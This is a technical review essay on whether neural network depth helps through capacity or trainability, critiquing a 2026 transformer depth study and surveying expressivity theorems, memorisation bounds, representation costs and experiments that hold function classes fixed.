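Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, trained transformers of 30 shapes, with up to about 7 billion parameters, and concluded that language models should be wider and shallower. They proposed a critical depth of about 2.43 times the natural logarithm of the width, beyond which extra layers make a model worse. By this formula GPT-3, with 96 layers, is about four times too deep. They trained every model with AdamW, a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and a single random seed, and did not scale the residual branches with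 depth.

At width 512, the loss was 3.435 with 16 layers, 3.468 with 24 and 3.441 with 32. A 24-layer network can copy the 16-layer one and set the output weights of its extra blocks to zero. The nesting argument for plain image networks therefore applies here too, and the 24-layer network's higher loss must come from training or chance. Fahim and Karim also attribute it to training, arguing that gradients fade on their way back to the early layers, which then learn too slowly.

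That explanation fits AdamW poorly, because it rescales each weight's gradient, which makes the step size largely independent of the gradient's size. They also measured the fading after 1,000 steps, halfway through a 2,000-step warm-up, when the learning rate was still rising.

The appendix contains one small learning-rate sweep, entirely at a depth of 16:

| Peak learning rate | Loss at 16 layers |
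|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.11 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.05 |
| 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.15 |

The appendix does not give the width for these runs, but their best loss matches that of the main 16-layer network of width 1,536. So the shared rate was the best of three for 16 layers, and 16 layers was then the best depth at width 512. Doubling the rate raised the loss by 0.10. That is three times the difference in loss between 16 and 24 layers at width 512, and close to the 0.12 by which a 64-layer model's loss exceeded a 32-layer model's at 7 billion parameters.

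The deeper networks plausibly needed lower learning rates. If the exponents that Wu and colleagues measured with Adam applied here, each doubling of depth would need a rate about 2.3 times lower, and a rate twice too high was enough to worsen the result by 0.10 in the sweep. This is only a rough argument, because Dey and colleagues found that long, well-tuned runs are less sensitive to the rate. The shared rate may also have hurt the wide models, since wider networks tend to need lower rates too.

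The single seed adds further doubt. Fahim and Karim write that fixing it makes the differences "purely a function of the depth-width configuration", but networks of different shapes start from different weights even with the same seed, so each loss is one sample from an unknown spread. Their standard errors measure how the loss varied near the end of a single run, which is a poor guide to how much a second run would differ. At width 512, the rise from 16 to 24 layers could easily be variation between runs, as could the improvement from 24 to 32, which goes against the claimed trend.

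The larger models provide stronger evidence of a problem at great depth. With about 1 billion parameters, the loss rose 5.6 per cent, from 2.821 at 24 layers to 2.978 at 80 layers and width 1,024. The 80-layer network has a width-to-depth ratio of 12.8. Dey and colleagues used the same text collection and a somewhat larger model, and found that a ratio of 11.8 raised the loss by at most 1 per cent under CompleteP. Even under µP, their far more extreme 179-layer shape raised it by only 3.6 per cent. The training recipe is therefore a likely cause of much of the increase at 80 layers, although the two studies also differ in other ways.

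The proposed formula also fails on the paper's own data. At 3 billion parameters, the best of five depths was 40 layers, but the formula gives 19. At 7 billion there were only two models, so the better one may not be near the optimum. The paper's tables list the deeper of the two at both 6.38 and 7.08 billion parameters. The smaller figure matches the paper's formula for counting parameters, and if it is correct, the deeper model would be 7 per cent smaller than the other.

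The data support a narrower claim, that very deep and narrow transformers ended with a higher loss under this recipe and learning rate. Testing the broader claim would need several learning rates at every depth, scaled residual branches and a few seeds per shape.

### Comparable training, different function classes

µP and its depth extensions give networks of different shapes comparable updates, but they do not change what each shape can represent. Even with a perfect parameterisation, the lowest achievable loss of a nonlinear network can vary with its shape, so comparisons between shapes would remain partly ambiguous.

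Under CompleteP, a difference of 0.044 remains between the 32-layer and 179-layer networks. The deeper network is less than half as wide, so neither function class obviously contains the other. The difference could arise because narrow layers cannot represent something useful, or because the 179-layer network is still further from its minimum than the 32-layer network is from its own. Tuning each network separately would make the comparison fairer but would not distinguish these explanations, because both minima would still be unknown.

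## Why capacity and trainability are entangled in finite nonlinear networks

Adding layers to a linear network does not let it compute any new functions, but this is not true of networks with nonlinear activations. When one small ReLU network feeds its output into another, the combination can usually compute functions that neither could compute alone. Adding a nonlinear layer therefore changes both the functions the network can represent and the optimisation problem.

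### How composition multiplies pieces

The standard example is the tent map,

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½) + 2·ReLU(x − 1)

which one hidden layer of three units can compute. It rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, falls back to 0 at x = 1, and is zero everywhere else. Now feed T(x) into a second copy of T. While x goes from 0 to ½, T(x) covers the whole interval from 0 to 1, so the second copy draws a complete tent. It draws another while x goes from ½ to 1. The result has two teeth and four linear pieces, and each further copy doubles both numbers, so k copies give a sawtooth with 2ᵏ pieces.

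With one input, each ReLU unit in a single hidden layer adds at most one kink, so such a network needs at least 2ᵏ − 1 units to represent a sawtooth with 2ᵏ − 1 kinks.

| Tent maps k | Linear pieces | Deep network: units (parameters) | One hidden layer: minimum units (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 15 (58) | 31 (94) |
| 10 | 1,024 | 30 (118) | 1,023 (3,070) |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 60 (238) | 1,048,575 (3,145,726) |

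*A lattice-based approach to the expressivity of deep ReLU neural networks* (2019) explains the general rule that widening a layer adds functions together, which adds their pieces, while deepening the network composes functions, which multiplies their pieces. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, shows that a network with l layers of m ReLU units has at most (2m)ˡ pieces. Two hidden layers would therefore need at least 512 units each to represent the last sawtooth in the table.

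Shallow networks cannot closely approximate a fine enough sawtooth either. In the version of Telgarsky's theorem that Zhao presents, the target is a sawtooth formed by composing L² + 2 tent maps. Any ReLU network with at most L layers and 2ᴸ units has an average error above a constant that does not depend on L. By the bound above, such a network has at most about 2^(L²) linear pieces, a quarter as many as the target. At least half of the teeth therefore contain no kink of the network, so the network is linear across each of them and cannot follow the rise and fall.

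The sawtooth has one input, and the gap grows as the network gets deeper. Eldan and Shamir proved in 2016 that with many inputs, one extra layer can be enough to create a gap. *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Parkinson, Ongie and colleagues, 2024) summarises this result and two later ones as showing that some functions of d inputs need only polynomially many units (in d) at depth 3 but exponentially many at depth 2, even for a rough approximation. These depth separations all concern the floor.

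### Equal parameter counts, unequal capacity

Sawtooth targets favour depth by design. Memorisation capacity, the number of examples a network can fit whatever their labels, is a more neutral measure. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (Yang and Yang, 2026) bounds it for networks with L hidden layers of width W. The N inputs lie in a unit ball of fixed dimension, at least δ apart, and each has one of C labels. If C is fixed and δ shrinks no faster than a power of N, Yang and Yang prove that fitting every such data set requires W²L² of at least order N, up to logarithmic factors. They also construct networks of about this size that can fit every such data set.

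A network with L hidden layers of width W has about W²L parameters, and the number of examples it can memorise grows roughly as W²L², its parameter count times its depth. Networks with 4 hidden layers of width 1,000, 16 of width 500 and 64 of width 250 all have a W²L of 4 million, but their W²L² is 16, 64 and 256 million respectively. Deep and shallow networks are commonly given the same number of parameters to make a comparison fair, but this does not give them the same capacity.

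These figures indicate a trend but leave out large constants. To fit a million points in ten dimensions, at least 0.001 apart and with ten possible labels, one setting of Yang and Yang's construction uses a network 30 units wide and 8,371 layers deep, which has nearly 8 million parameters. They also cite an earlier result that one hidden layer can fit N points in d dimensions with 2N + d parameters, or about 2 million here. With similar settings, the deep construction needs fewer parameters only above roughly ten million points.

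The construction also shows that a network's theoretical capacity can depend on solutions that training would not find. It projects the points onto a line, sorts them into blocks, and packs the inputs and labels of each block into the binary digits of two long numbers. Later layers then extract the digits until they reach the matching input. In the example, a block has 90 points, whose inputs fill one number of 5,040 binary digits. Training normally uses numbers of at most 32 binary digits, so an ordinary run could not store this solution.

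The advantage of depth also depends on the labels and inputs. If the labels can be arbitrary real numbers, as in regression, a network needs at least as many parameters as examples at any depth, and W²L of order N is enough. The same holds for discrete labels if some inputs are exponentially close together. In these cases, networks with equal parameter counts have equal memorisation capacity, up to constant factors.

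### Why unlimited width does not settle the matter

Removing the limit on width seems to solve the problem. Cybenko proved in 1989, as Telgarsky recalls, that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a cube arbitrarily well if it is wide enough. Deeper networks can do the same, so all the error floors are zero. In the kernel limit, ReLU networks of different depths even share an RKHS.

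Networks of different depths still need weights of different sizes to represent the same function. The representation cost R_L(f) is 1/L times the smallest sum of squared weights that a network of depth L and unlimited width needs to represent f. Parkinson and colleagues point out that training with weight decay, if it reaches the global minimum, minimises the training loss plus a multiple of R_L(f). Depth therefore affects which function training selects from the many that fit the data, as it did in linear models.

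If the offsets are not penalised, R₂ for a function of one input is the sum of the absolute changes in its slope. The sawtooth made by composing ten tent maps has slopes of 1,024 and −1,024, and its slope changes add up to 2²¹, or about 2.1 million. A network with one hidden layer therefore needs squared weights that sum to at least 4.2 million, however wide it is. The squared weights of the eleven-layer network made of tent maps sum to 675. Starting near zero, gradient descent would have to move the shallow network's weights a distance of about 2,048 to reach a solution, while the deep network has a solution about 26 away.

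Costs at different depths are hard to compare, however. Ongie and Willett (2022), in *The Role of Linear Layers in Nonlinear Interpolating Networks*, study networks with a single ReLU layer, in which a product of L − 1 matrices replaces the input weight matrix. With unlimited width, the function class is the same for every L. For functions of one input, they prove that

R_L(f) = R₂(f)^(2/L)

One extra linear layer thus cuts the cost of the sawtooth from 2²¹ to 2¹⁴, or 16,384. But the cost of every other function changes by the same formula, so the extra layer doesn't change how functions rank by cost or which one is the lowest-cost fit to a given data set.

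With several inputs the ranking does change. Ongie and Willett show that adding linear layers amounts to penalising the singular values of the input weight matrix, each raised to the power 2/(L − 1). At L = 2 this is the usual sum of squares, at L = 3 it is the plain sum, and as L grows it approaches a count of the non-zero singular values. Deeper versions therefore tend to prefer functions that vary along only a few directions. For example, take two ReLU units with input weight vectors of length 1 and output weights of 1. With these weights, the cost depends on whether the units respond to the same direction:

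| Depth L | Same direction | Perpendicular directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 1.59 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 1.32 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 1.15 | 2.00 |

The fit with the smallest weight norm does not always align the units. At L = 3, with training inputs on two rays, it aligns them when the rays are 0.55π apart but not when they are 0.52π apart. *ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers are Biased Towards Single- and Multi-Index* (2023) found that practical training, which may not reach the global minimum, also tends towards few directions. Inserting linear layers is the closest nonlinear counterpart to the linear networks of the earlier sections, but it does not show what an extra nonlinear layer does.

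Nakhleh and Nowak (2026), in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, argue that the sum of squared weights favours deep networks. Without offsets, doubling every weight in a ten-layer ReLU network multiplies its output by 1,024 but the sum of squares only by 4. They use a stricter norm that fully counts this amplification. With one input, a function with norm 1 at some depth then has norm at most 2 with one hidden layer, and the sawtooth made by composing ten tent maps has norm at least a million at every depth. The sawtooth depends on the amplification, because composing tent maps scaled to a height of ½ or less produces only a single tent. Depth still matters under this norm with two or more inputs, since some pyramid-shaped functions have a finite norm at depth 3 and an infinite one at depth 2. For networks trained with weight decay, the sum of squares is the more relevant measure, because weight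 decay penalises it.

Parkinson and colleagues avoid comparing costs across depths by asking how many examples each depth needs. Their target function takes two d-dimensional unit vectors and applies a sawtooth with 3d cycles to √d times their inner product. They compare learners that pick the best available trade-off between training loss and representation cost. At depth 3, a number of examples polynomial in d is enough to reach any given accuracy. At depth 2, the expected error stays above 0.0001 unless the number of examples is exponential in d, even if the learner chooses the trade-off that works best on new data. The target's representation cost at depth 2 is exponential in d, so the learner selects a function with a much lower cost that merely fits the examples. The paper also proves that any target learnable with polynomially many examples at depth 2 is also learnable with polynomially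 many at depth 3.

Both networks have unlimited width here, so the whole difference comes from representation cost. The theorem assumes that the learner finds its optimum, so it doesn't cover gradient descent or training speed. Its bounds are also loose. The guarantee for depth 3 grows as d¹⁵, and the target becomes steeper without limit as d increases.

### Functions that deep networks can represent but not learn

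A lower minimum error helps only if training can approach it. In *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019) study classification tasks built from fractals. The simplest fractal is made by removing the middle third of the interval from 0 to 1, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on for n rounds. Points in the remaining pieces are positive examples and points in the gaps are negative ones. A ReLU network of width 10 and depth 2n + 1 can separate them perfectly, because each block of layers folds the two halves of the fractal on top of each other. A network with one hidden layer needs exponentially many units in n to do the same.

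The difficulty depends on which gaps the negative examples come from. If they come from all rounds equally, a shallow network can do fairly well by cutting out the large gaps. If they all come from the last round, a shallow network does hardly better than guessing. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz prove that a deep network also fails in this second case. With high probability over the starting weights, the gradient of the average loss is exactly zero and the error is 50 per cent. The network starts with few kinks, which almost never fall inside the tiny remaining pieces, so the network is linear on each piece. The gradient contributions of the positive and negative examples in each piece then cancel.

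The theorem assumes hinge loss (a standard classification loss), small uniform starting weights and offsets fixed at ½. It also needs very fine fractals. For a network of depth 5 and width 100, and a failure probability of 99 per cent, its condition requires at least 43 rounds of fractal construction, which leaves gaps narrower than 10⁻²⁰. Double-precision numbers cannot resolve gaps this small.

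Malach and Shalev-Shwartz's experiments show a similar effect at a realistic scale. They trained networks with Adam on 50,000 points from a two-dimensional fractal built in five rounds. When the negative examples came equally from all rounds, deeper networks were more accurate for their size, and a wide enough network of depth 5 had almost no error. The best accuracy at depth 5 dropped sharply as the negative examples moved to the finer gaps. Capacity cannot explain this drop, since a network that classifies the evenly spread version almost perfectly already handles the finest gaps. They conjecture that gradient-based training fails in general when shallow networks cannot do noticeably better than guessing.

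Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021) prove a version of this conjecture in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*. Their result covers gradient descent on the exact expected loss, with inputs uniform on a cube of fixed dimension. The deep network has smooth activations, standard initialisation and polynomially many weights, and it is trained for polynomially many steps. Its loss hardly changes from its starting value if no depth-3 ReLU network, even one of more than polynomial width, can beat the constant prediction of zero by more than a negligible amount.

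The sawtooth, rounded to the labels 1 and −1, meets this condition. Deep networks can represent it, so their lowest achievable loss is zero, but gradient descent barely reduces their initial loss, and all the loss that remains is optimisation gap. If a deep and a shallow network were both trained on this task, their loss curves would both be flat, which could be mistaken for evidence that the networks have similar capacity.

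Malach and colleagues also cover statistical-query algorithms, which use approximate averages over the data instead of individual examples. These algorithms can learn a class of functions slightly better than guessing if and only if a kernel model of polynomial size can approximate the class slightly better than guessing. In one of their examples, depth-3 networks can represent every function in a family, but polynomial-size depth-2 networks cannot approximate most of them even slightly better than guessing. No efficient statistical-query algorithm can learn this family, whatever network it trains.

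Neither theorem covers ordinary stochastic gradient descent. Malach and colleagues cite a result of Abbe and Sandon that training on one example at a time can, with a suitable network, imitate any efficient learning algorithm. Proving that this method fails would therefore require unproven assumptions from fields such as cryptography. The theorems also do not cover the functions of Eldan and Shamir, which shallow networks seem able to approximate in part.

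### Deep networks that learn what shallow ones cannot

The condition of Malach and colleagues requires a shallow network to do only slightly better than guessing. A deep network may still learn a function well when a shallow one can capture only a small part of it. Ren, Wang and Lee prove that this happens in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (July 2026). The earlier separations of this kind that they cite mostly compared two layers with three, while theirs compares any constant number of layers with a number that grows as the logarithm of the input size.

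Each input is a string of d random signs (1 or −1), where d is a power of two. The target function multiplies the signs in pairs, then multiplies those products in pairs, and so on up to the product of all d signs. It then adds up the products from every level, weighted so that each level contributes an equal share of the variance. With d = 1,024, there are ten levels, and each contributes a tenth of the variance.

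The shallow networks are limited by approximation error. Ren and colleagues show that low-degree polynomials can approximate any constant-depth network of polynomial width if its activations are smooth and its weight matrices do not stretch signals much. These polynomials cannot capture the part of the target made up of products of √d or more inputs, which accounts for at least a third of its variance. For large enough d, the network's root-mean-square error is therefore at least 0.25 on a target of typical size 1, whatever the training algorithm.

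The result for the deep network requires a proof that training works, and both the architecture and the algorithm are chosen to make this possible. Each layer computes all products of up to two features, taken from the original inputs and the previous layer's outputs, with one trainable weight per product. The layers are trained in order, each on fresh examples. Within a layer, gradient descent on the squared loss fits one weight at a time, starting from zero, and a threshold then removes the small weights. Each layer thus finds the products that occur in the target and passes them to the next layer, which combines them.

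This does not contradict Malach and colleagues, because simple models can learn the first level. A kernel model that uses all products of two inputs can capture that level's share of the variance, which is a tenth for d = 1,024. Each level that the network learns makes the next one easy to find. A shallow network can gain almost nothing on the sawtooth, so training has no comparable starting point there. Together, the two results suggest that a deeper network's extra capacity is useful in training when the target has parts that become learnable one after another.

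Both results rely on conditions far from practice. The lower bound excludes ReLU and, for two hidden layers, applies only if each weight matrix lengthens a signal by less than a factor of d^(1/4096). Allowing a factor of 2 would require an input dimension d above 2⁴⁰⁹⁶. The deep network needs polynomially many examples, but for d = 1,024 the formula gives about 10³⁵ per layer, even without its constants and logarithms. Ren and colleagues leave open whether training all the layers of a standard network together would learn the same functions.

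## Experiments that hold the function or function class fixed in nonlinear networks

Theorems about sawtooths and fractals prove that a network can be able to represent a function that training fails to find, but they do not show whether capacity or trainability explains the difference between a particular pair of trained networks. Experimenters have tried to answer this by fixing the function class, the target function or the function at the start of training, or by choosing tasks with a known solution.

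### Linear layers inside a nonlinear network

The factorisation used in linear networks also works inside a nonlinear network. Engineers replace one weight matrix W with a product W₂W₁, with no activation between the factors, and multiply them into a single matrix after training. If the middle layer is wide enough, the network can represent the same functions as before, and only the starting weights, the number of trained weights and the path of gradient descent change.

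The end-to-end equation still applies to the split matrix because its derivation uses only the gradient G of the loss with respect to the product. The derivation holds however G changes, including when other layers are learning. With balanced factors and very small steps, the inserted layer therefore preconditions the gradient of W exactly as it would in a linear network.

Arora and colleagues tried this on a small convolutional network for MNIST from a TensorFlow tutorial. They split the hidden matrix mentioned earlier, and also split the 512 × 10 output matrix into a 512 × 10 and a 10 × 10 matrix. The two changes added about 250,000 weights to the original 1.6 million, roughly 15 per cent, and the training loss fell much faster per step.

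A badly chosen learning rate does not seem to explain this, because the difference was similar after a separate search over ten base rates for each network. The split also changes the starting point, because when every weight has a standard deviation of 0.1, the entries of the product of the two hidden matrices start with a standard deviation of about 0.23. But reducing the standard deviation in the split layers to as little as 0.001 hardly changed the curves. This is good evidence that the split makes optimisation easier, though it comes from one small network on an easy data set. Arora and colleagues expected extra linear layers to speed up some nonlinear networks and not others.

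ExpandNets (Guo et al., 2020) applied the idea to convolutions by expanding each kernel over its input and output channels during training. *DO-Conv* (2020) expands the kernel over its spatial positions instead. It notes that ExpandNets had shown an advantage only on compact networks, which were far less accurate than mainstream ones.

Other designs add linear layers side by side. RepVGG (2021) trains a 3 × 3 convolution, a 1 × 1 convolution and a shortcut in parallel, then merges them into one 3 × 3 convolution. ACNet adds extra kernels over the centre row and centre column. Without normalisation, such branches do little more than change the learning rate of each kernel entry. If an entry is the sum of three trained numbers, all three receive the same gradient, so the entry moves three times as fast. In ACNet the centre entry would move at triple speed, its four neighbours at double speed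 and the corners at normal speed. This preconditioner is fixed, whereas the one from stacked layers depends on the weights. In practice each branch also has batch normalisation, which depends on the current batch, so the branches are not linear during training and the function classes match exactly only after the merge.

A similar calculation applies to *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Quadruped Locomotion* (2024), which trained controllers for four-legged robots with an evolution strategy. This method perturbs the weights at random and moves them towards perturbations that score well. Enlarging the weight matrices during training, by copying inputs and summing outputs, improved learning. Each original weight then equals the sum of a block of n trained weights. For a plain evolution strategy, this is the same as training the original weight with a learning rate n times as high and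 perturbations √n times as large. The paper suggests that the high-dimensional loss landscape is responsible for the improvement. Tuning the learning rate and perturbation size in the original network would test the simpler explanation that these two settings are responsible.

Some methods of this type change more than the parameterisation. *Boosting Pruned Networks with Linear Over-parameterization* (2022) expands the layers of a pruned network into linear stacks, fine-tunes them and contracts them again. It also adds a training signal that preserves similarities between activations, which changes the objective. *DepthShrinker* (2022) replaces convolutions with larger blocks that contain activations, and removes those activations after training. Its function class is larger during training, so any gain could come from capacity as well as optimisation.

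### Training one network to imitate another

Distillation fixes the target function by training one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher, already trained on the data. If the student succeeds, its function class must contain a function close to the teacher's, but if it fails, the cause could be either its capacity or its training.

In *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, Ba and Caruana (2013) trained shallow networks to imitate a deeper teacher, to test whether shallow networks lack the capacity of deep ones. Their main task was TIMIT, a speech sound recognition benchmark. The teacher averaged the outputs of nine convolutional networks and had an error of 18.5 per cent.

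| Network | Error, trained on labels | Error, trained to imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Three hidden layers of 2,000 units | 21.9% | – |
| One hidden layer of 8,000 units | 23.1% | 21.6% |
| One hidden layer of 400,000 units | 23.6% | 20.0% |

The shallow network of 8,000 units can therefore represent a function as accurate as the one the deep network learned, so its function class did not cause its worse result when trained on the labels. Ba and Caruana list both networks at about 12 million parameters, but the layer sizes they give imply only about 4 million for the imitating network, which would strengthen this conclusion.

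The experiment is less informative about optimisation. Ba and Caruana found that shallow networks trained on the labels began to overfit before learning an accurate function, and interpreted imitation as a form of regularisation. So the deep network's advantage on the labels came at least partly from better generalisation. Ba and Caruana also placed a linear layer of 250 units before the hidden layer, which greatly sped up training. Since the input has 1,845 features, this layer limits the rank of the input weight matrix and shrinks the function class.

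On images, shallow students did worse. Urban, Geras and colleagues (2016), in *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?*, trained students on CIFAR-10 to imitate 16 deep convolutional networks with a combined accuracy of 93.8 per cent. They gave students of different depths the same number of parameters and tuned each separately with Bayesian optimisation, a search that uses earlier results to choose the next settings. The table gives their test accuracy.

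| Convolutional layers in student | 1 million parameters | 10 million | 31.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.5% | 87.3% | 87.7% |
| 2 | 87.9% | 90.0% | 90.3% |
| 3 | 90.7% | 91.9% | 92.3% |
| 4 | 91.3% | 92.6% | 92.6% |

The largest student with one convolutional layer was slightly less accurate than the smallest with two. No student without convolution exceeded 74.3 per cent. Urban and colleagues concluded that accurate models of this size need several convolutional layers. They tuned the students thoroughly because poor training alone could make a student fail.

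Later work showed that this worry is serious. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) gave the student the same architecture as the teacher. The teacher's weights are then a perfect solution for the student, so the lowest achievable imitation loss is known and any excess is an optimisation gap.

For a small network on MNIST, with enough examples, the student made the same predictions as the teacher on over 99 per cent of test images. For a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, the student agreed with its teacher on only 79 per cent of the student's training images after 300 epochs. Agreement was 83 per cent after 5,000 epochs in runs without weight decay. Switching to the Adam optimiser lowered agreement.

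Stanton and colleagues then started the student at a weighted average of random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's share was 0.25 or less, training still ended at a poor solution. When it was 0.375, the student's agreement with the teacher rose to nearly 100 per cent. Starting the student from the teacher's initial weights made no difference. So a good solution existed and gradient descent could stay at it, but could not reach it from an ordinary initialisation.

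This weakens any inference from a failed imitation to a lack of capacity, including part of Urban and colleagues' argument. When Stanton and colleagues trained students to imitate groups of networks, enlarging the student also had very little effect on how closely it matched them. Some of their students were more accurate than the teachers, so they must have learned a different function. Ba and Caruana's students matched the accuracy of a deep network, but they may also have computed a different function.

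Extra width may make it easier to learn a function that a narrower network can already represent. In *Expand-and-Cluster* (2023), students with more units than their teachers were trained on the teachers' outputs, then reduced by clustering to roughly the teachers' size. This recovered the weights of most teachers, including fully connected networks for MNIST with three hidden layers of 30 units. These teachers are far smaller than the residual networks of Stanton and colleagues, so the two results do not conflict.

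### Copying one architecture into another

A convolutional layer is a fully connected layer with two restrictions. Each unit takes input from only a small patch of the image, so most weights are zero, and units at different positions share the same weights. For any convolutional network, there is therefore a fully connected network that computes exactly the same function.

d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2019), in *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions*, used this to compare two fully connected networks with the same architecture, and so the same function class, but different starting weights. They trained a network with three convolutional layers on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs, saving copies along the way. They converted each copy into its fully connected equivalent and trained it for another 100 epochs without the restrictions. For comparison, they trained an ordinary fully connected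 network of the same architecture from random weights.

The ordinary network reached a test accuracy of about 57.5 per cent. A network converted before any training reached about 62.5 per cent, although it inherited only the pattern of zeros and repeated weights. The original convolutional network reached about 72 per cent, and networks converted after around 20 epochs exceeded that.

The converted networks all drove their training loss towards zero, so the control mostly shows which of many well-fitting functions training finds. They also stayed near their starting pattern. The weights that started at zero never accounted for more than 8 per cent of the total weight norm, compared with about 97 per cent in the ordinary network. The restrictions evidently helped early in training and were unnecessary later.

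The difference in learning rates weakens this comparison. The convolutional network trained at 0.1 and the fully connected ones at 0.01, and d'Ascoli and colleagues say it is unclear which rate would be fair for networks of such different sizes. They saw the same pattern with Adam and with a larger network on CIFAR-100.

The same method could compare depths, since a deep network can contain an exact copy of a shallower one, as the nested-class argument requires. An earlier method, Net2Net, grew small networks into larger ones in this way, but its purpose was to save training time.

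### Tasks with a known solution

Experimenters can also choose a task for which theory guarantees a solution at a given depth. Heo, Ngotiaoco and colleagues did this with word problems in *Why Depth Matters in Parallelizable Sequence Models* (2026). Each symbol in a sequence stands for an action, such as rearranging some objects, and the model must output the result of applying all the actions in order. Their hardest case uses A₅, a set of 60 rearrangements of five objects.

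They proved that log₂T + 1 layers are enough for any word problem of length T, which gives eight layers for length 128. They trained several types of model with one to eight layers on A₅ and recorded the longest sequences on which each exceeded 90 per cent training accuracy. Transformers improved with depth, roughly following the trend of the bound. Signed Mamba, which processes a sequence by updating a running state, reached length 35 with five layers. It did no better with six or seven layers, and reached only 36 with eight.

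The theorem does not show that the difference between 36 and 128 is an optimisation gap, because the trained models could have been too narrow to represent the solution. The construction behind the theorem may need a state whose size grows like nᵀ/T, where n is the number of symbols and T is the length. Even for two symbols and length 36, that is about two billion numbers, ignoring constants.

The comparison between depths is better evidence. Heo and colleagues report that some deeper models did worse than shallower ones. If the extra layers can pass their input through unchanged, the deeper models must have trained worse, by the nested-class argument. They leave the cause open, mentioning both gradient-based training and the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Limited precision alone would not explain the worse results, because a deeper model could copy the shallower one and perform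 the same arithmetic.

Three easier word problems need only two layers in theory. Signed Mamba with two layers solved two of them completely and got 19 per cent of sequences right on the third. AUSSM, a similar model, failed on all three even though its layers can represent a wider range of updates. These scores come from sequences of up to twice the training length, so they also reflect generalisation.

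### Drawing weights at random

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, replaced the optimiser with Guess and Check, a procedure that draws random weights until one setting brings the training loss below a threshold. Training speed therefore plays no part, and depth and width can affect the result only through which functions random weights tend to produce.

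They studied matrix factorisation, where a product of weight matrices has to recover an unknown low-rank matrix from a few measurements. Without activations, networks of any depth represent the same function class if they are wide enough. Suppose the unknown matrix is 2 × 2 with every entry 1, and the measurements reveal three entries. In a very wide network with random weights, the entries of the product are nearly independent, so fitting three of them gives almost no information about the fourth. In a very deep network, the product is nearly always close to rank one, as in the long products of Gaussian matrices discussed earlier. The fourth entry of a rank-one matrix follows from the other three, so here it must be about 1.

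Alexander and colleagues prove that as width k grows, the chance that Guess and Check generalises well approaches the chance for random weights that ignore the data. With Gaussian weights, the difference shrinks as 1/√k. They also prove that the chance of poor generalisation falls as 1/d as depth d grows. In their experiments with rank-one 5 × 5 matrices and 15 measurements, Guess and Check generalised worse as width increased and better as depth increased. Gradient descent generalised well at every width and depth tested with linear and tanh activations.

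Depth and width can therefore affect test error even when capacity and the optimiser are the same, but the direction of the effect depends on the task. The depth theorem assumes a rank-one target, which deep random products favour, and the same bias should hurt when the target has higher rank. The two theorems also use different random weights, because only the depth theorem rescales the product to a fixed size.

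Experiments on ordinary networks have given conflicting results. Alexander and colleagues report that Chiang and colleagues found Guess and Check about as good as gradient descent, and better in wider networks. Peleg and Hein identified confounding factors in that study. In their own experiments, Guess and Check was worse than gradient descent, did not improve with width, and got worse with depth.

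### Choosing what to match

Outside these special designs, experimenters usually match networks on some quantity, such as parameters, computation or training loss, and the choice can determine the result. In the invented example from the first section, network S has a higher floor than network D but halves its gap every 10 steps, while D takes 20. Suppose that the two have equal numbers of parameters but each step of D needs twice as much computation, as can happen with convolutions, whose computation also depends on image size. Suppose also that S runs at its best learning rate and D at half of its own, and that doubling D's rate would let it halve its gap every 10 steps.

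| Comparison | Loss of S | Loss of D | Lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal parameters, 60 steps each | 0.213 | 0.169 | D |
| Equal computation, 60 steps for S and 30 for D | 0.213 | 0.386 | S |
| Equal computation, D's learning rate doubled | 0.213 | 0.169 | D |

The function classes are the same in every row. The result is different for a target loss of 0.22. Before the learning rate changes, D reaches that loss in slightly fewer steps than S but uses nearly twice the computation.

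The most common rule is to match parameter counts, but this does not give networks of different depths equal capacity, as the results on memorisation showed. The rule is also ambiguous for linear expansions, because Arora and colleagues' network has 15 per cent more weights than the original during training and the same number after merging. The ranking of depths can also depend on the parameter budget. Among Urban and colleagues' student networks without convolution, three hidden layers were best at 1 million parameters and two at 31.6 million, though by less than a percentage point in each case.

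Comparing networks at equal computation or equal training time can favour shallow ones, which run well on parallel hardware. Ba and Caruana's deep models took 8 to 12 hours to train, while the shallow networks trained to imitate them took one or two hours, even though some had more parameters. Comparing networks at equal training loss removes the effect of training speed, so only generalisation is compared. Guess and Check does this by accepting only networks whose loss is below a fixed threshold.

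Whatever the rule, each network also needs its own learning rate. *The Effective Depth Paradox* instead trained all eight of its image networks for 100 epochs with a starting rate of 0.01 and batches of 128 images. A shared rate does not remove the effect of tuning, although the study presents its single recipe as a way to ensure that differences come from the architecture.

Tuning each network separately also requires choosing a criterion for the best settings. Arora and colleagues selected the learning rate with the fastest convergence, whereas Urban and colleagues selected settings by accuracy on held-out images. A search for accuracy may select settings that train slowly, so the network it selects may not be the easiest to optimise.
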